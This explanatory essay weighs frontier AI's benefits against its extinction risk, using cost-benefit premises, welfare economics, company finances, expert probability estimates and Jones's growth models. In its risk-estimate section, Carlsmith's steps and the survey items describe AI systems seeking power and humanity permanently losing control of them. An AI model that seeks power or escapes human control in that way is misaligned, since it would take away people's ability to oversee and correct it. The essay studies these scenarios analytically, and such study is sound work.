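# Do the benefits of frontier AI justify its catastrophic risks?

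## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Some of the people who lead that work say it could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They defend continuing by pointing to what AI could do for medicine, science and living standards. Whether that defence works depends on facts, such as how large the benefits are and how likely the catastrophe is, but also on economics and ethics, because people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether to go ahead.

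Some of the people building frontier AI think the chance of catastrophe is high. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. These estimates concern different questions and rest on judgement, so averaging them would be a mistake. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". Still, when the people building a technology guess that it has a one in ten chance of causing catastrophe, most people would have reason to hesitate.

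The combination of alarm and enthusiasm is not new either. In June 2015, Sam Altman told a technology conference that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", then announced that he had just funded a venture in AI safety research. That venture was OpenAI, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

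As for the benefits, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published in November 2026, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But the same statement includes a promise never to build superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) if doing so would mean giving up human control, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The companies therefore hold that the risk is worth taking if it is handled as they propose, not that the benefits justify any risk.

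### The argument in five premises

The cost-benefit argument for proceeding is that frontier AI development should go ahead because its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. This argument depends on five premises.

1. The expected benefits to society are very large.
2. The chance of catastrophe is small enough.
3. The right way to weigh the two is to multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results.
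4. Going ahead now beats waiting, or first paying to make AI safer.
5. Those who take the risk are entitled to impose it on others.

How small a risk must be to count as "small enough" in premise 2 depends on the stakes. Suppose that AI can turn out in only two ways, a success worth *B* or a catastrophe that costs *L*, and that the catastrophe has probability *p*. Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results, as premise 3 requires, favours going ahead when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). The risk cutoff in a model is the probability of catastrophe below which going ahead is worthwhile, so here it is *B*/(*B* + *L*). The cutoff is 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as the success is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Two people can therefore agree that the risk is 5% and still reach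 opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the success.

Critics of premise 1 seldom deny that AI is useful, but they question who receives the benefits and whether company revenues reflect those benefits. Economists add that extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty, so an enormous rise in output could improve welfare only modestly.

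Premise 2 lacks data, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Amodei raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster and that the right choices can make the risks very small, so he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. That is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on premise 4, because if care lowers the risk, there is a reason to take that care first.

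Amodei accepts part of this and wants the field to slow down. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe development is possible. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to seek one.

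Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After Anthropic offered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, he revised the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Another objection to premise 4 does not depend on any company's plans. Because extinction is irreversible and a delay can usually be reversed, waiting has option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

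Premise 3 is a substantive moral position, although it looks like arithmetic. It implies that a 1% chance that eight billion people die is exactly as bad as the certain death of 80 million. Some critics reject that equivalence for losses that would leave nobody to recover or try again. Others accept the method but dispute the inputs, especially how much weight to give people who will live centuries from now. A third objection is to adding up gains and dangers at all, because the total can be positive even when the gains go to one group and the dangers to another.

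Premise 5 concerns consent. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The word "our" makes this an objection about consent, so better odds would not answer it. OpenAI's statement partly concedes the objection because, by Constantin's account, it leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Private incentives bear on both this premise and premise 2, because the people who judge the risk acceptable often profit from taking it.

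### Profit, social gain and permission

People arguing about AI often mix up whether a company profits, whether society gains on balance, and whether imposing the risk is permissible. Commercial value is what AI earns for its developers and investors. Social value is all benefits minus all costs, to everyone affected, whether or not anyone pays for them. Axios reported that a stock-market listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, which is evidence about commercial value only. That figure excludes whatever a cured patient gains beyond the price of the treatment. It also excludes harm to people who never dealt with the company, except to the extent that courts or regulators make the company pay for it.

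An episode from nuclear physics separates the questions clearly, because no one stood to make money from it. In the 1970s, physicists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California were preparing to collide heavy nuclei in an accelerator called the Bevalac. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) recalls a speculation that the collisions might create a new, denser form of matter, which would sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet within seconds. A committee considered the danger in private and produced a one-page report, dated May 1979. Based on that report, the laboratory completed an upgrade that allowed collisions of heavier nuclei. Few physicists ever saw the report, and when Kapusta later asked for a copy, the director's office could find no record of it.

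Kapusta says that no one seriously believed the disaster would happen, and the committee had decent physical reasons for its view. The experiments may well have been worth doing. But even if the benefits outweighed the risks, that did not settle who had authorised a handful of scientists to decide for everyone else, whose consent was still needed.

### Five terms from economics

Premise 3 requires an expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An $800 phone with a 5% chance of breaking this year carries an expected loss of $40, so insuring it for the year at $70 costs more than it returns on average. The cost of protection and the expected loss must cover the same period. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates this with tsunamis, where the yearly cost of protecting a coast should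 be compared with the expected loss per year, not with the total damage from one large tsunami.

Money is a bad measure of how much an outcome matters to someone. A pay rise of $10,000 matters far more to a person earning $20,000 a year than to one earning $500,000. Economists therefore use utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for a person. Extra money adds less utility as a person gets richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number called risk aversion, written γ (gamma). *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses the standard form, in which the value of one more dollar is proportional to *c*<sup>−γ</sup>, where *c* is consumption. If a person's consumption doubles, a further dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

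γ also determines which gambles a person will accept. Someone with a γ of 1 will take a bet that permanently doubles or halves their consumption if the chance of winning is better than even. With a γ of 2 the chance must exceed two in three, and with a γ of 3 it must exceed four in five. Much of the disagreement among the economic models of AI risk comes from differences in γ.

Governments compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 drivers each pay $1,000 for a safety feature that removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they spend $10 million to prevent one expected death. US policy uses about the same figure. Jones divides it by the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which gives roughly $250,000 per year of life.

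The method is based on small risks and is hard to extend to large ones. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, notes that consistent theories of choice give a constant value of life only below some level of risk, typically around one in a thousand. Someone who accepts $1,000 to run a 1-in-10,000 risk of death may well refuse $1 million to run a 1-in-10 risk, although the payment per unit of risk is the same. The probabilities Hubinger and Amodei have given are far above the range in which the $10 million figure has its usual meaning.

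The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits and harms get less weight than present ones. Someone who is indifferent between $97 today and $100 in a year has a discount rate of about 3%. At that rate, $100 a century from now is worth about $5 today, and a planner who applied the rate to lives would treat one death today as worse than nineteen deaths a century from now. There are ordinary reasons to discount money, such as the interest that savings earn. Pure time preference, the term philosophers and economists use for caring less about a death merely because it comes later, is much harder to defend.

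Finally, an external cost is harm from an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it and profit from it. A household with a wood stove gets the heat, but its neighbours get much of the smoke, so it burns more wood than it would if it had to breathe all the smoke itself. Extinction caused by AI would be an extreme case, because a developer's staff and investors, who would also die, are a tiny fraction of the people at risk. The law usually makes the injurer pay afterwards, which would be impossible after extinction.

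### How cost-benefit analysis reached AI

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, applied these tools to human extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to Parson's review, Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion by counting six billion deaths, doubling that number to allow for future lives not lived, and valuing each life at $50,000. He devised this low value himself for risks below one in a million, and Parson found none of the reasons for it persuasive. Posner then divided what society spends each year on avoiding a disaster by what the disaster would cost. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would be about right. If the best estimate of the true probability is much higher, society is spending too little.

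Posner's analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York shows how much such a calculation depends on the probability assigned to catastrophe. Some people feared that the collider might produce "strangelets", particles of exotic matter that could, under a string of unlikely assumptions, convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Posner estimated the collider's net benefits at $400 million before counting this danger. He put the chance of annihilation at one in ten million a year for ten years, which at a 3% discount rate gave an expected loss of $500 million, $100 million more than the benefits. Parson instead used one in 500 million a year, an upper bound from the European laboratory CERN. This reduced the expected loss to $10 million, well below the benefits. Physicists regarded both probabilities as far too high, and nobody could measure either one.

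Parson concluded that the exercise is useful because it forces people to ask what a risky project is for, but that the numbers are too malleable to settle the decision. The same warning applies to AI, where the probabilities are at least as uncertain and the supposed benefits vary far more. Posner himself gave AI little space, and he set superintelligent machines aside because they seemed to need decades of further science.

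In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated human extinction as a subject in its own right, with AI among the possible causes. He argued in 2003 that even very long delays to technology can be worth accepting if they make an existential catastrophe less likely. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that conventional cost-benefit analysis can break down for global disasters because, as the American Economic Association summarised their result, each potential catastrophe changes how much other risk people want to bear. It may therefore be a mistake to assess AI without also considering risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

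Models specific to AI followed from 2023. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that society may do best to delay adopting a transformative technology whose harms are partly irreversible. Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction, and Tom Houlden extended that model in 2024 to include progress in safety. Jones presents his results as a way to clarify the trade-off and, according to SIEPR, cautions that they are not predictions or prescriptions.

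In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom makes the strongest case for proceeding. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. His 2003 paper had pointed towards patience, but the two are consistent because they count different people. The earlier paper took the impersonal view, which also counts the welfare of people who might never be born, and on that view a delay of centuries matters little compared with a safer future. The later paper takes a person-affecting view and considers only people alive today, most of whom would die before a long delay ended.

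## What AI earns, what it is worth to society and what it could destroy

Anyone who weighs the benefits of frontier AI against its dangers needs a figure for each. Company accounts provide the most reliable figures, but they measure only commercial value. Estimates of social value are rougher, and estimates of the chance of catastrophe are the roughest.

### Company earnings and spending

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing power bought under short contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

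OpenAI earned less than Anthropic and lost more. Its revenue for the quarter was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud-computing partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

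Google's AI income is harder to isolate because its parent company, Alphabet, still earns most of its money from search and other consumer services. The nearest figure is for Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to businesses. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In the same quarter, Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

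The companies have promised to spend much more. Anthropic's commitments come to $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Another $213.8 billion, approximately, either depends on conditions, such as partners finding finance, or can still be cancelled, according to 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026). Alphabet lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), though that total covers the whole company.

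Spending on this scale is evidence that companies expect large profits. But it also takes up chips, electricity and engineers that could have gone into other things, so an account of AI's value to society has to subtract the value of those resources.

Investors seem to share the companies' expectations. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and early trading briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A share price reflects the profits that shareholders expect to receive, but it is a poor measure of catastrophic risk because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Anthropic did tell investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*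 (2026). Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). They include both the end of humanity and the loss of key staff, because these disclosures are meant to warn people about threats to their investment.

### Why revenue is a poor measure of social value

Revenue leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, which economists call consumer surplus. Someone who would pay $100 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $80, and someone who uses a free version contributes no subscription revenue. Google's Gemini app has a billion users, according to Xinhua, and many of them pay nothing.

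Price cuts can reduce revenue while increasing the benefit to customers. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Customers who would have bought the same amount at the old prices gained what the company lost on their purchases.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure this surplus in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98 a month, or about $97 billion across 82 million users in 2024. The main providers' American revenue was roughly $7 billion. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the method may overstate the gain. Even if it overstates the gain fivefold, the surplus was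 more than twice the revenue.

Revenue can also overstate social value. If two companies suing each other both buy AI to write longer legal briefs, the AI developer gets paid twice, but the companies may be no better off. Revenue also counts a fraudster's subscription the same as a doctor's. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that AI systems can help create the wants they satisfy, in which case a customer's willingness to pay is weak evidence of benefit. Ruan would instead measure how much a technology adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. The comparison is sensible because some AI revenue only replaces spending on older services. But Ruan deliberately offers no formula, so the proposal cannot yet be used to calculate a benefit to weigh against the risk.

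In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu showed how much GDP could overstate AI's benefits. He started from an experiment in which students wanted about $53 to give up a social media platform for a month while others stayed on it, but would have paid about $19 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Many were using the platform only because others did. Acemoglu calculated that if AI created new products of this kind worth 2% of GDP, GDP would rise but welfare would fall by 0.72% (2% multiplied by 19/53). The calculation is an illustration, because nobody has measured how much AI spending resembles social media in this respect.

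### Estimates of the benefits

Acemoglu's estimate of the ordinary economic gains is also low. He estimated that AI could do about 20% of work tasks and that using it would be profitable in 23% of those, so it would affect about 4.6% of economic activity within ten years. He expected it to cut costs there by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in productivity of 0.66% over the decade, and he put the rise in GDP at around 1%.

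The cost savings came from experiments with the AI tools of 2023. Studies from that period found gains in writing and customer support, especially for less experienced workers, but Ruan points out that they covered narrow tasks over short periods. AI has improved greatly since then, so 0.66% is better read as an estimate of what early tools could do than as a limit on AI.

Other forecasts are far higher. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares studies whose forecasts range from a few per cent of extra GDP over a decade to growth that keeps accelerating. It attributes most of the gap to whether forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. AI researchers generally expect it, while most economists do not. The low forecasts also allow for slow adoption and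 limited demand.

Amodei's forecasts are at the high end. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, that human lifespans might double, and that poorer countries' economies might grow by 20% a year. He reasons that progress depends on the supply of very good researchers, which AI could multiply. The main objection is that research also needs experiments, and some take a long time. Measuring ten-year survival in a clinical trial, for example, takes at least ten years. AI could still help by choosing better experiments, so the objection casts more doubt on how fast progress would be than on whether AI would speed it up.

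Some of AI's benefits are already measurable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The software company's revenue doesn't measure these benefits, because it would be the same if the hospital had paid the same amount for a worse product.

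The trial did not establish how many lives the extra detections will save. It tested a specialised program for reading mammograms, which poses no extinction risk and does not require more powerful general-purpose systems. A defence of frontier AI has to rest on benefits that only frontier AI can bring, and most of those are still forecasts.

Researchers disagree about whether AI improves people's well-being. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of well-being published up to the end of 2024 and classed 44% as positive on balance and 46% as negative. Studies of income and health leaned positive, while studies of inequality, social cohesion and employment leaned negative. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and over half of the studies were conceptual work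 without new data. The split does suggest that a single total for AI's effects would hide a lot, including how much of the extra income workers would receive.

### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

People have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe in several ways. The simplest is to ask experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a tournament in which AI specialists argued for months with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, split the danger into steps and estimated the probability of each in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that several outlets have reported, including The Straits Times (2026)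 in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

| Source | Year of estimate | Event | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | None | 5% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | None | 10% (median) |
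| Karger and colleagues, AI specialists | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Ten years | Above 10% |

Other estimates lie well outside this range. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation, puts the risk at 75% if there is a full-speed takeoff, in which AI rapidly builds better AI and nobody slows the process down. The overall risk could be much lower if such a takeoff is unlikely. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has put the risk below 0.01%.

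The wording of a question can double the estimate people give. The survey's median was 10% for catastrophe from losing control of AI but 5% for catastrophe from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but the result shows how uncertain their estimates were. The answers also varied more widely than the median suggests, since the average was above 10% on every version of the question, as Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). O'Neill and colleagues cite the same survey's finding that 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, although about two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

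Time horizons matter just as much. Hubinger's 10% estimate is about three times the specialists' 3%, but his covers ten years and theirs covers more than seventy. If a 10% risk recurred every decade from 2026 to 2100, the total chance of extinction would be about 54%. Hubinger may well think the danger is concentrated in the next few years, in which case this calculation would not apply to his estimate.

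Carlsmith's method breaks the risk into steps, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect and shows where two people disagree. He gave a 65% chance that building AI capable of planning and acting strategically would be feasible by 2070, and 80% that people would then have strong incentives to build it. He put 40% on safe versions being much harder to make than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. He then put 65% on some of these systems seeking power in very damaging ways, 40% on this growing until humanity had permanently lost control, and 95% on the outcome being an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and together they multiply to about 5%. Raising the two 40% figures to 60% would bring the result to nearly 12%. Each estimate is still a judgement, and errors compound when the estimates are multiplied.

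Months of argument in the tournament did little to bring the superforecasters and the specialists together, which suggests that they don't disagree simply because some of them have thought about it less. The superforecasters have the better general record, but they earned it on questions that resolve within a few years, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Both groups also underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. It reached that standard in July 2025. One missed forecast does not prove that their extinction estimates are too low, but it weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate because of their record.

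Experts may disagree about AI's risks because they see the technology differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried participants were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning about the subject may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it.

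*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessing the risks of frontier AI is hard even before anyone assigns a probability, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. When regulators assess a new drug, by contrast, they know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it. An analyst of AI risk who relies on past events will in effect give a probability of zero to any disaster that has not yet happened.

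Carpenter and colleagues base their remedy on terrorism insurance. American insurers must estimate their losses from detailed imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write AI disaster scenarios in similar detail and a separate team of insurance underwriters to repeatedly estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They expect this to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague danger often looks less likely once someone has to spell out how it would happen. But the method would leave out any disaster nobody had imagined, and the underwriters would have no past claims to check their estimates against.

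Hardly any of the research on extinction is quantitative like this. Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed studies of AI and existential risk and classed 86% of them as conceptual. The published probabilities are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, and that anyone who confidently puts the risk at zero needs an argument. But they are not precise enough to distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% one, and many cost-benefit calculations depend on a difference of that size.

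### Benefits and dangers in the same unit

Multiplying expected deaths by the value of a statistical life expresses the risk in dollars. A 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of 3.4 million lives. At $10 million each, that comes to $34 trillion. Jones does the same calculation for one person and gets $100,000, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

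Spread evenly over twenty years, $34 trillion is $1.7 trillion a year, or about 6% of American GDP. AI would have to be worth that much to Americans every year, after costs, to make up for a 1% risk of extinction. The $97 billion consumer surplus for 2024 was about one-seventeenth of that. Acemoglu's 1% rise in GDP, once fully realized, would be worth roughly $290 billion a year, or one-sixth. By this method, AI's current benefits and those in cautious forecasts are too small to justify even a 1% risk.

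Medical benefits could change the answer. If a year of life is worth about $250,000, one extra healthy year for every American would be worth $85 trillion, two and a half times the cost of the 1% risk. This comparison assumes that AI would deliver the extra year and that people could not get it more safely another way.

The $34 trillion is an underestimate, partly because it excludes about 96% of the people alive today. Counting all eight billion at the American value would raise it to $800 trillion, although governments in poorer countries use much lower values because their citizens can afford to pay less for safety. Those values don't measure how much people's lives matter. The $34 trillion also excludes everyone who might have been born later, and whatever is lost when a civilisation ends beyond the individual lives. Finally, according to Parson, a constant value of life stops being reliable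 at a risk of about 0.1%. The 1% risk is ten times that, which also makes the $34 trillion too low.

On the other hand, the calculation may overstate the risk added by proceeding, because it attributes the whole 1% to that decision. If one country or company stopped, others might continue and some of the risk would remain. AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics. The calculation should use the change in total risk that a particular decision causes, which is even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

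### The largest benefits and dangers tend to come together

Jones argues that the same AI that could transform medicine and living standards could also cause a catastrophe, because both depend on its being far more capable than people. This is a reason not to estimate the benefits and the risk separately and then combine them. A data centre full of AI systems as good as Nobel-winning biochemists might cure cancer, but someone could also use it to design a virus ten times as deadly and as contagious as smallpox.

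Suppose that AI is equally likely to turn out modest or extremely powerful. Modest AI brings a benefit of 1 and no risk of extinction, while powerful AI brings a benefit of 99 and a 20% risk. The average benefit is 50 and the average risk is 10%, so combining the averages gives an expected benefit of 45. The correct figure is 40.1, because the risk is present only when the benefit is large. The error grows as the risk from powerful AI rises. Neither figure subtracts the harm of extinction itself, which is also greater in the powerful case because people whom AI had made richer would have more to lose.

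Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that future models might soon make AI progress twice as fast as its average pace from 2018 to 2024, according to 吕, although it had not concluded that any existing model had reached that point. Faster progress would bring the medical benefits sooner, but safety research could fail to keep up.

Usefulness and danger don't always go together. The Swedish mammography program is useful but not dangerous, and an AI that was very good at hacking but poor at biology would be dangerous without helping to cure disease. Developers may also be able to weaken the connection by making powerful systems safer.

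One common argument for AI is inconsistent. Someone who puts the risk near zero because they think AI will never be very capable cannot also count on it to cure most diseases within a decade. A supporter who claims both large benefits and a tiny risk has to argue, as LeCun does, that people can build AI more capable than themselves and reliably control it.

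## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, Jones uses two small mathematical models to examine how much risk of human extinction a society should accept from AI in exchange for faster economic growth. In most of his calculations, AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. Even with benefits this large, the acceptable risk ranges from one in three to zero. Much of the difference comes from how much people who are already well off would gain from becoming far richer.

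### An AI that society can switch off

In the simpler model, society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off. During each year of use, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* and humanity faces a probability δ (delta) of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown from its starting level *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the chance that humanity is alive is *e*<sup>−δ*T*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. To keep the mathematics easy, Jones assumes that society chooses *T* and faces the whole risk at once. If it survives, consumption stays at the higher level for ever, with no further growth.

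Write *u*(*c*) for the utility a person gets from a year of life at consumption *c*, and count death as zero. The best *T* is the one that makes this expression as large as possible:

*e*<sup>−δ*T*</sup> × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>)

Population size and the discount rate would only multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best *T*.

One more year of AI gives each person a δ chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of δ*u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by *gc*. Each extra unit of consumption adds *u*′(*c*) to utility (economists call this marginal utility), so the gain is *gc* × *u*′(*c*). Society should continue while the gain exceeds the loss and stop when the two are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives the rule:

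*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g*/δ

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing utility by *u*′(*c*) converts it into money, and dividing that by *c* converts the money into years of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so valuing a year of life at $250,000 makes *v* about 6. The ratio *g*/δ is the growth society gets for each unit of risk. There is a stopping point because *v* rises as people get richer. They have better lives to lose, while a 10% increase in their consumption adds the same utility as before if γ is 1, and less if γ is above 1.

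If *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, the ratio is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of today's six. How long that takes depends on γ. When γ is 1, *v* rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so raising it by 4 requires consumption to grow by a factor of *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. When γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, with today's consumption counted as 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, a rise of 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, consumption has to grow by only 27%, which takes 2.4 years and carries a total risk of 2%.

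If δ is 2%, the ratio is only 5. Jones sets *v*, the value of a year of life, at 6 today for every γ, so society should stop the AI at once. With 10% growth, the break-even risk is about 1.7% a year. In this model, γ affects how long to run the AI but not whether to start.

Oddly, when γ is 1, making the AI safer increases the total extinction risk that society should accept under the rule. If δ falls to 0.5%, society should run the AI for 140 years, until consumption has risen more than a millionfold, at a total extinction risk of 50%. With a γ of 2, society should stop after 11 years, at a risk of 5%. Few people would accept a 50% chance of human extinction to become a million times richer, which is a reason to distrust a γ of 1 for risks this large.

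### A single gamble on permanent growth

In the second model, society either accepts or rejects AI and cannot change its choice later. If it accepts, it faces a single, immediate risk of extinction, and if it survives, consumption grows by 10% a year forever. If it rejects AI, consumption grows by 2% a year with no such risk. Discounting and ordinary deaths together reduce the weight of future utility by 2% a year.

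Let *U*<sub>0</sub> be the total discounted utility of the future without AI, and *U*<sub>AI</sub> the total with AI if humanity survives. With an extinction risk of *p*, the gamble is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*U*<sub>AI</sub> exceeds *U*<sub>0</sub>. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − *U*<sub>0</sub>/*U*<sub>AI</sub>, the share of the AI future's value that AI adds. If AI would raise the value of the future from 95 to 100, society should accept a risk of up to 5%.

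Jones calculates the cutoffs for 10% growth and for a singularity, meaning an AI that makes consumption infinite. He uses a γ of 1.01 to approximate 1.

| γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These figures apply only if AI does not lengthen lives. If it did, the cutoffs for a γ of 2 or 3 would be several times higher.

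In Jones's work, if γ is 2, someone who accepts the AI specialists' median estimate of a 3% extinction risk should gamble on explosive growth, while someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% should not. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) therefore overstates its case when it says that the growth outweighs the risk in Jones's work only if γ is close to 1 or people expect to live much longer.

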